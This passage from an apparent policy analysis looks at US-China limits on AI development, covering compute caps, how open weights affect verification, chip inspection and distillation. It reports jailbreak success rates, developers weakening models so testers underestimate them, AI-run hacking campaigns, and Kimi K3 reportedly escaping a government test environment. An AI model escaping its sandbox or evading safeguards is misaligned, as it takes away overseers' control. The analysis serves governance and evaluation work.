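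A laboratory that finished three such models in a year would spend up to 270 days waiting under a 90-day rule, and 42 days under Anthropic's. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Even so, 270 days is a large part of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei reportedly says American laboratories have, so the United States would have good reason to want China to adopt the same rule.

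Anthropic's wording would not work well in a mutual rule. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, the closed American model would wait, while both Chinese models could be used immediately to develop their successors. The two governments could fix this by applying the wait to each laboratory's strongest new model, whatever its rank in the world. The rule would then bind both countries from the first day, without the fivefold room that a compute cap would leave.

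Any required wait before a laboratory could use a new model for research would also have to delay publication of the model's weights. If Moonshot had to wait 90 days to use a model for research but could publish it after 12, other laboratories could use it for research before Moonshot could. Once the weights were published, anyone with enough chips could use the model or a modified version for AI research, so a government that wanted to control such work would have to regulate users. For now, published weights would make little difference to the leading laboratories, which have better models of their own, but they would matter more if open models caught up.

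Another gap applies to open and closed models alike. Claude, Anthropic's model, reportedly writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems. If a limit held back a new version while an older one kept writing code, most of the automation would continue. Limiting the pace of AI-driven research would eventually require measuring how much of the research AI was doing, and each laboratory would probably measure that differently.

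### The same limits with closed Chinese models, or an equal China

Two thought experiments help separate the effects of openness from those of China's weaker position. In the first, every Chinese developer closes its models tomorrow and nothing else changes. A compute cap at 10²⁶ still leaves the largest Chinese developer room to increase its compute fivefold. A capability threshold still stops the American laboratories first, and a waiting period that covers only models that advance the frontier still does not apply to Chinese models. These inequalities therefore result from China's weaker position rather than from openness.

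In the other case, China draws level in compute and ability, and its developers go on publishing. A cap and a capability threshold for closed models then restrict both countries equally, but a ban on publication still burdens one country far more than the other. Testers still have to allow for what people might do to an open model, and a waiting period still has to delay its release. Further training on published weights is still hard to count. These problems come from openness, and most arise because a rule for the original developer does not bind everyone who can change or use the model.

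The argument is therefore right that most single limits would restrict the countries unequally, but openness is not the main cause. It adds little to the difficulty of defining a limit on new training runs, but much more to the difficulty of defining the limits that Amodei and others now favour, which concern what a model can do or how people use it.

Some of the inequality between the two countries' positions is deliberate. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety cooperation with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has written in its scenarios for 2028 that tighter controls on chips and distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest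 Test* quotes the Global Times calling the September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. A state newspaper would probably have been hostile anyway, but China would be accepting a limit on the pace of its AI development from a rival that meant to keep it short of chips.

Others doubt that the American lead is long enough for Amodei's purposes. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. Lifland proposes that American laboratories pause first, partly to show Beijing that they are serious. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), thinks the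 lead is larger than Amodei does, because he doubts that China would push the frontier forward much on its own. If he is right, the United States could accept a less equal bargain.

In one such bargain, the United States would accept a compute cap that restricted it first, and China would agree to delay publishing weights. Each would give up something it valued, much as the two sides did in 1972, but the United States would take the greater risk. If the deal collapsed after a year, Chinese developers could publish everything they had withheld the same day, although the older models would have lost some of their value. An American laboratory that had skipped a large training run would need months to complete it. American negotiators would probably ask for a limit on Chinese training as well, set low enough to take effect before China reached 10²⁶ FLOP.

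## What published weights reveal about a rival's restraint

On the pessimistic view, open-weight release makes it harder for China and the United States each to check whether the other is keeping an agreement. Assessing that claim requires a comparison with closed models, because companies that sell access to them also keep a great deal private.

### What outsiders learn from a release

Anyone who downloads a model can measure it. Qwen's model card for the open version of Qwen3.8-Max describes 92 layers with 512 experts in each. If an expert consists of three tables of 8,192 by 2,048 numbers, as is usual in this kind of network, the experts alone contain:

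92 × 512 × 3 × 8,192 × 2,048 ≈ 2.37 trillion parameters

That is nearly all of the 2.4 trillion that Alibaba claims, and anyone with the files could count the rest. With enough hardware, they could also run the model and see what it can do.

The files don't record how much text the model learned from. Some developers report the amount separately, as Moonshot did in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), but Qwen's card for the August model gives no figure. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba also left out the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from, which would have helped outsiders work out when it was trained.

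| What a rival wants to know | If the developer publishes weights | If it only sells API access |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design | Anyone can inspect them | The developer may keep them secret |
| Abilities | Testable in private, without safeguards | Testable through the developer's service, with safeguards on |
| Amount of training text | Known only if the developer reports it | Known only if the developer reports it |
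| Training data | Usually secret | Usually secret |
| Stronger unreleased models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training runs under way | Unknown | Unknown |
| Use of models inside the company | Unknown | Unknown |

Publishing weights doesn't leave a rival knowing less about the developer in any row, but it doesn't help in the last three, which matter most for development restraint. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's launch announcement, shows how little a rival can learn from release dates. Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Its staff must have had a working model before either date, but outsiders can't tell for how long.

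### Estimating the compute behind a model

If two governments agreed to cap training compute, each would want to know how much compute went into the other's models. Outsiders can estimate this by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens it was trained on, then by six, because each token takes about six operations per active parameter. The computer multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

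Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion parameters for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × 95 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The token count is an assumption. The nearest published figure is Alibaba Cloud's statement that the older Qwen3-Max was trained on 36 trillion tokens. With 20 trillion tokens the estimate would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and with 60 trillion about 3.4 × 10²⁵. An error of that size would hardly matter under a cap of 10²⁶, which Alibaba would have needed about 175 trillion tokens to reach, but it would matter a great deal for a model that seemed to be just under the cap.

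The formula also leaves out several kinds of computing. One is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. These attempts take compute, but a token count for the main training run does not include them. The Kimi K2 report describes reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments, but its figure of 15.5 trillion tokens covers only the earlier training.

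Published weights also don't reveal failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared what companies spent on computing for research with the estimated cost of training the models they released about three months later. The companies included MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers of open-weight models. If final runs account for less than half of that spending, and an operation costs about the same in a final run as in other research, a developer with a final run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. A cap on individual runs would not count the experiments, so a developer could try to pass off a forbidden run as a collection of them.

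Compute also doesn't translate directly into ability. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that changes to the design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If so, Moonshot could match a K2-style model with 40% of the compute. A rival that tracked only compute would miss such an improvement, but one that read the report could try to copy it.

Estimates for closed models are usually rougher. Epoch AI labels its figures by precision, and for some closed models it estimates the compute that would probably be needed to reach their test scores. It gives GLM-4-Plus, an older Z.ai model sold through an API, a low-precision estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is higher than the 2 × 10²⁵ that ChinaTalk, also citing Epoch, gives for the largest Chinese models, so both numbers should be treated with caution. Good estimates are also possible without published weights. Epoch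 rates its figure for Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as high-precision because it knows the training time and the available hardware, and has xAI's own statements. A government that wanted to reassure a rival could have its companies disclose the same facts without publishing any weights.

All these methods miss models that developers never announce. Epoch AI, for example, counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. By that count, xAI's Grok-3 was the first to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, but another laboratory may have passed that threshold earlier with an unannounced model.

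### What government testers found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested Chinese models in some depth. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to an article in Just Security.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. The difference in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

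CAISI published these results with a statement from the US commerce secretary that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The politics are a reason to treat the results with caution, but because the weights are open, anyone who doubts the 94% figure can download the same DeepSeek model and test it.

That December, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far, though only modestly better than V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the two tied at 40%, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also found that the Kimi model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Testers working only in English would have missed most of this. A rival that has the weights can test for such behaviour, but it still has to think of the right test.

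DeepSeek's V4-Pro is the best example of how published weights help outsiders test a model. CAISI (2026) ran it on rented chips, so it did not have to send secret test questions to DeepSeek. Two of the nine benchmarks it used were not public, including PortBench, which CAISI built to test how well a model rewrites software in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, close to the 96% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

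On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or the model may have learned from questions like those in public tests. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so its figure is harder to dismiss as selective. If a mutual limit depended on a model's ability, neither government could rely on the developer's own scores.

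The gap was smaller in cyber tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

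The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result was being able to run any code on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so K3 would do worse against a well-protected company. Ding and Anderson report that K3 also got out of an AISI test environment, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

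The institutes published the first version of this assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were due, so they could learn a good deal without them. However, they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. AISI planned to test K3 the same way as the other open models once it could download the weights.

To compare K3 with American models, the testers ran the American models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched off, which presumably required the companies' help. A Chinese institute repeating the comparison could test K3 fully but would probably get only the public, safeguarded versions of the American models. Washington can therefore examine Chinese models more closely than Beijing can examine American ones, and Beijing could reasonably ask for similar access as part of any deal.

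Weakening a model before release could also mislead testers. According to Ding and Anderson, Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it. If a developer did this but kept a stronger version for itself, a rival who tested only the public weights would underestimate the developer's abilities.

### How much to infer from silence

Suppose American analysts think there is a 20% chance that a Chinese developer has finished a model stronger than any it has released. Six months pass and the developer releases no such model. How far the analysts should lower their estimate depends on how often this developer releases a new model within six months of finishing it.

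It helps to imagine 100 such cases. In 20 of them the stronger model exists, and in 80 it doesn't.

If the developer has a stronger model in 20 of 100 cases and publishes 90% of such models within six months, it will publish in 18 cases and publish nothing in the other 82. It has an unpublished stronger model in two of those 82, so six months without a release lowers the chance that it has one from 20% to about 2%.

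If it publishes only 30%, it will stay silent in 14 of the 20 cases. The chance is then 14 in 94, or about 15%.

A developer that had trained a model in breach of an agreement would have a strong reason not to publish it. If every hidden model were of this kind, nothing would be published in any of the 100 cases, and the chance of a hidden model would still be 20%. When a developer that usually publishes promptly has published nothing new, that is therefore good evidence that it has not moved ahead in the ordinary course of business, but no evidence that it is keeping to the agreement.

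In practice, analysts would not know which sort of developer they faced. If 10 of the 20 hidden models broke an agreement and were never published, and the other 10 came from a developer that publishes 90% of the time, 11 of the 91 cases with no publication would involve a hidden model. The chance of a hidden model would fall only from 20% to 12%, and 10 of those 11 models would be violations.

The 90% figure would also be hard to establish. Moonshot has promised weights in advance and then released them, but this record would not include a model that it trained and abandoned without outsiders knowing. Even a complete record would be a poor guide to behaviour under an agreement, because the agreement gives a developer a new reason to hide models.

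This arithmetic depends on how promptly a company launches its models, not on whether it publishes their weights. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max through its API, rivals learned that the model existed just as surely as if they had been able to download it. If a closed American laboratory always put its best model on sale within weeks, a gap between its launches would be equally informative. Openness therefore helps only if companies that publish weights also launch their models sooner.

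A mutual ban on publishing frontier weights could leave the two governments with less evidence about AI development than they have today. Developers might respond by not launching those models at all, and their silence would then become normal.

### Checking chips instead of models

A published model shows the minimum computing its developer must have used, but a rival has to count the developer's chips to estimate the maximum. For example, 20,000 NVIDIA H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. If a developer with that many chips then published a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, inspectors would still have to account for two-thirds of the computing. The developer may have used it to serve customers, run experiments or train an undisclosed second model.

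Verification would start with declarations, in which each government would give the other a list of its large data centres, the chips in them and the training runs it planned. China's export registration does not give other governments this information, because companies report to Beijing, and only about technology that leaves the country.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and examines where enforcement would fail first. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for attention to the dangers of AI. To enforce such an agreement, inspectors would have to monitor declared sites, ensure that new chips went only to those sites, and find existing undeclared chips.

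Koopmanschap and Barten think new chips are the easier part, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. But an agreement would also have to cover Huawei, so China would have to let inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips or stop production there. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze the legal and sovereignty problems, which seem likely to be the hardest.

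#### Watching the declared sites

Inspectors could begin counting chips with existing methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as "currently deployable" and compares them with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of declared nuclear material. But visits take a lot of labour and show only what is there on the day. The strictest audits would combine surprise visits with continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception, and the paper cites a judgement that these are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

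Enforcing export controls could provide some practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive. Video inspection is less invasive because most of the intrusion happens during setup. The paper also proposes asking chip owners at short notice to send back a few chips, which would be difficult for anyone who had resold them. It suggests that such checks could later support an international agreement. Using them on exports would test the methods, but not whether two rivals would accept them from each other.

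Counting chips does not show how they are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Some use features of the chips, others use outside equipment such as power sensors and network taps, and others depend on people, including whistleblowers. Amodei proposes evaluators inside each company, who would add another check that depends on people and could see how staff were using unreleased models.

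Each side would naturally suspect monitoring equipment made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method that does not need a processor both sides trust. The method monitors the link between a data centre's chips and the outside world instead of the chips themselves. A record of that traffic could later help inspectors check a developer's account of what its chips had been doing.

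Under a limit on training, developers would still want to run their existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would distinguish this permitted use from forbidden training, and warns that users might disguise one as the other. Published weights would not help with another of the paper's suggestions, that inspectors review training data, for instance to enforce a limit on text written by other models.

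Open weights could help with another check, though, on how a company uses its chips. Suppose a company declares that it used its chips all week to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could pick some of the recorded questions, run the same model themselves and see whether the answers match. To do this they would need the model's weights, which a company with a closed model guards from rivals. If the weights are already published, inspectors from the other country could download them without learning any secret.

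These methods are still largely at the research stage. China and the United States have no AI agreement under which they could have tried them on each other's data centres.

#### Finding the sites nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first. They cite work by Epoch AI, which identified data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China but not to particular companies. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency would probably do better.

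Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment. A site just below that threshold could power roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train a model as large as China's largest, in about 58 days. They could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations after about nine and a half months. The site's owner would still need to get the chips without anyone tracing them, and to keep the staff quiet.

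The strongest argument for the pessimistic view is that published weights make violations harder to detect. Detection gets harder as the compute needed for a violation falls, and modifying a published model takes far less compute than training one from scratch. The fine-tuning example in the previous section took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which sixteen H100s could perform in about nine hours. Those chips would fit in an ordinary office, where satellites would not detect them, and the people using them might live in a country that had not signed any agreement.

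Misuse of a published model is hard to observe, but that has little to do with whether Moonshot or Alibaba is secretly training a stronger one. A frontier training run still needs thousands of chips for weeks, and inspectors would look for those chips in the same way whether or not the developer had published its weights.

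## What would keep advancing if frontier training stopped

An agreement to stop training stronger models would not affect the models that people have already downloaded. If only American laboratories stopped, Chinese developers a few months behind them would keep training. The effect of a pause would therefore depend on how far people can improve existing models and how much Chinese developers' progress relies on American advances.

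### Nobody can recall a published model

Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, considers AI models harder to remove. Technicians can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product, and its buyers may never learn which model it contains.

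Developers in Japan and Singapore already have the Chinese weights they need to keep working through a pause in frontier training. In March 2026 Japan's Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese laboratory Abeja also received government funding for a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is based on Qwen too.

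None of these products is at the frontier. Ordinarily, a company that expects a much better model in three months has little reason to spend a year improving the one it has. If frontier training stopped, that work would be more worthwhile, so a pause could speed up the improvement of published models.

### How far people can improve a finished model

Outsiders can improve a model by fine-tuning it, giving it tools, or letting it do more computing before it answers. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford University and his colleagues tried fine-tuning and extra computing on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Alibaba had published in 2024. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 hard questions with worked solutions took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The fine-tuned model, called s1, solved 15 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with eight for the original model.

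The researchers then made s1 reason for longer by having software add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop. This raised its score from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. With so few problems, that gain could be luck, but the earlier jump from eight to 15 is harder to explain that way.

Tools matter more for practical work. In July 2025 the research group Agentica and the hosting company Together AI trained a newer Qwen model, also with 32 billion parameters, to repair software by searching files, editing them and running programs. It fixed 42% of the bugs in a widely used test set with one attempt at each. It fixed 59% when it made 16 attempts at each and other software picked the most promising, which took roughly 16 times as much computing per bug.

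Gains on the strongest models would probably be smaller. The Qwen models in these experiments were fairly small and their developers had left a lot of room for improvement, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai already train their flagships to reason at length and use tools. The worked solutions for s1 came from one of Google's Gemini models, which was better at mathematics than the Qwen model. Some of what looks like independent improvement therefore depends on frontier models, and would slow once outsiders had learned what they could from the best existing ones.

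Developers can also improve their older models. On 23 November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If independent tests confirm this, a limit based on the size of new models would still allow considerable progress.

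### DeepSeek and the attacks in 14 countries

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike found that a China-linked hacking group had been using a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names the group as VAPOR PANDA and its software as ARTEX. The campaign began on 17 October and in less than a fortnight targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American chip and defence firms. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had got inside nine of them.

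The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes the original finding that one ARTEX system attacked organisations "in at least 14 countries over an 11-day window". News reports have often shortened this to attacks in 14 countries. The number refers to where the targets were, and does not mean that people in 14 countries were misusing DeepSeek.

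ARTEX is a harness, software that gives a language model tools and organises its work. It divides an intrusion into tasks, assigns them to several AI agents and keeps a shared record of what they find. A person gave the instructions in Mandarin. The planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, roughly as much text as 10,000 novels. In this campaign, the group got more out of an existing model by adding tools and computing power, although nobody has measured how much more.

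This is weaker evidence about open weights. ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek's, and VAPOR PANDA also used another commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. It is unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines or used an API. If it used DeepSeek's own API, DeepSeek could have closed the account, as any seller of a closed model could.

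Hackers misuse closed models too. CrowdStrike also studied four groups active between May and August and found that they had mostly used versions of Anthropic's Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. Open weights are evidently not necessary for this sort of crime. They matter more when a developer wants to cut the attackers off, because it can't revoke access to weights they have already downloaded.

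Withdrawing code after its release achieves little, as ARTEX shows. Its developer took the code down in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including translated versions and a commercial edition.

Newer published models may be more dangerous than the ones used in these attacks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. In July, British and American government testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. If the September report is right, a pause starting today would leave the public with a model about as capable of cyberattacks as Mythos Preview.

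### How a follower learns from a leader

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". To make its model better at programming, for example, a developer can send the teacher thousands of problems, keep the solutions that work, and train the student to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so the teacher can be a closed model accessed through an API. The developer can also use the teacher to write new exercises or grade the student's attempts.

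Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and academics openly distil models too. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters report, quotes the same researchers warning that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

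A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that training on an American model's answers appeals to Chinese teams because they can pay for an expensive question once and reuse the answer as often as they like. If a team then publishes its model, everyone who downloads it also gets some of the American model's ability. A closed American model can therefore improve open-weight models without its owner's consent.

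### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot made 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made about 150,000, less than 1% of the total. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once.

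Anthropic released a new Claude model while monitoring MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its requests to the new model. This is the most useful detail for judging how closely followers track leaders.

The US government made broader accusations on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list. The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), which summarizes the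 advisory, Z.ai had used billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to teach its models to reason.

The number of distilled tokens is a poor measure of how much the Chinese companies gained. Ten billion tokens would be 0.03% of the text that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. But developers mostly use distilled examples late in training, to teach a model particular skills, and s1 improved a lot after only 1,000 examples.

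### Beijing's denials

Beijing has rejected the accusations each time. In April a foreign ministry spokesperson called American claims about the laboratories' intellectual property "utterly groundless", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In July the commerce ministry argued that Chinese companies had released their models very soon after the American ones, that some Chinese models already led in ability, and that American companies distilled Chinese models too, according to a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism (2026).

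The argument about release dates has some force, since a company needs time to collect answers and train on them. But developers can add distilled examples near the end of training, and the MiniMax episode suggests they can start collecting them within a day of a model's release.

After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation to learn from one another, and that China would retaliate if Washington used the practice as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. In July, according to NDTV, they told American officials in Chengdu that they were open to acting against actual theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

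### What the evidence establishes

Chinese researchers have trained models on the outputs of American models and have said so in their own papers. In a 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

The large covert campaigns remain allegations. Anthropic says it traced them through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders cannot inspect its records. Anthropic also sells closed models and favours the chip controls that it says distillation undermines. Its account is detailed and the American agencies support its main points, so large-scale distillation probably took place, but its claims about particular companies are harder to check.

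Nobody has shown how much of China's progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies put a number on it. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. The effect of a pause on Chinese progress would depend on which account is right.

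### Would the followers overtake or slow down?

The case against a one-sided pause is that the leader's rivals would keep advancing. They have their own researchers and publish original methods, and Moonshot claims large efficiency gains from its own designs. If they need only a few months to catch up, the paused leader gives up its advantage for little extra safety, and companies it trusts less take the lead.

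The reply is that staying close behind is easier than leading, because a follower can skip many of the failures a leader goes through to find out which expensive ideas work. OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step before DeepSeek published R1, so DeepSeek at least knew the approach was worth trying. Followers can also learn from leaders' products and papers, even if they never distil leaders' models. If most of followers' speed comes from these advantages, they will slow down when the leader does.

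Both arguments can be partly true. A follower might reach the leader's current level quickly and then struggle to go much further.

### A simple model of catching up

Suppose American models are four months ahead, about the lag that Epoch AI found between open and closed models, and both countries have been improving at the same speed. Let d be the share of the Chinese developers' progress that depends on the leader continuing to advance. When the leader stops, the followers lose that share and continue at 1 − d of their old speed. They still have four months' worth of progress to make up, so:

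months to catch up = 4 ÷ (1 − d)

They catch up in four months if d is 0, eight months if d is 0.5, and 20 months if d is 0.8. If d were 1, they would never catch up.

The formula assumes that followers stop learning from the leader as soon as it pauses. But the leader's existing models would still be better than theirs, and if it kept selling access, the followers could keep distilling those models until they caught up. That might take about four months, whatever the value of d. They would slow down only after that, with no better models left to distill. The table compares the two assumptions.

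| Share of progress that depends on the leader (d) | Reaches the frozen frontier, if learning stops at once | Reaches it, if existing models keep teaching | Gets four months beyond it, if learning stops at once | Gets four months beyond it, if existing models keep teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 4 months | 16 months | 12 months |
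| 0.8 | 20 months | 4 months | 40 months | 24 months |

The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Followers can still distil a laboratory's old models after it stops making discoveries, but they have no new discoveries to copy. A high d therefore makes it harder for followers to overtake the leaders than to catch up with them.

The starting gap may also be longer than four months. CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4-Pro would double every figure in the 4 ÷ (1 − d) column, and any secret American models would lengthen the gap further. The figures also depend on steady progress, although a new method could speed the followers up, and on the followers' computing power growing as before. With new American limits on renting chips abroad, the followers may slow down for reasons unrelated to learning from the leader.

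### How to estimate the followers' dependence

The best evidence would come from a developer that lost access to its teacher models while everything else stayed the same. If it then took nine months to produce a flagship model instead of the usual six, its pace would have fallen by a third. The part of d due to distillation would then be about 0.33.

Something like this may be happening at Z.ai. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The delay suggests that d is above zero, but we can't use it to estimate d because the reports rely on anonymous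 sources and the delay has at least two causes.

According to the same report, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Using that estimate would give a d of 0.5, but this value would measure Moonshot's dependence on rented chips, which an American pause in training would not take away.

When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If only one or two American laboratories paused, Chinese developers could learn from the others, and d would be lower than if they all paused.

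A developer could run a cleaner, controlled experiment by training two copies of a model, one with answers from American models and one without, and comparing them on private tests. Chinese laboratories could do this easily, but they have little reason to publish the result while Washington is threatening sanctions. Outsiders could instead look for skills in which a Chinese model leads. It can't have learned those just by copying a weaker American model, so each confirmed case would be evidence for a lower d. The commerce ministry mentions front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website, as one such skill.

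### Three kinds of pause

What continues during a pause depends on who joins it and whether it covers publication.

| Activity | American pause alone | Pause in both countries | Pause in both, with release restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stronger American models | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Training stronger Chinese models | Continues | Stops, or continues up to a shared ceiling | Stops, or continues up to a shared ceiling |
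| Publishing new frontier weights | Continues | Continues for models already trained | Stops |
| Improving weights already public | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Training in other countries | Continues | Continues | Continues, without new weights from either country |

#### An American pause alone

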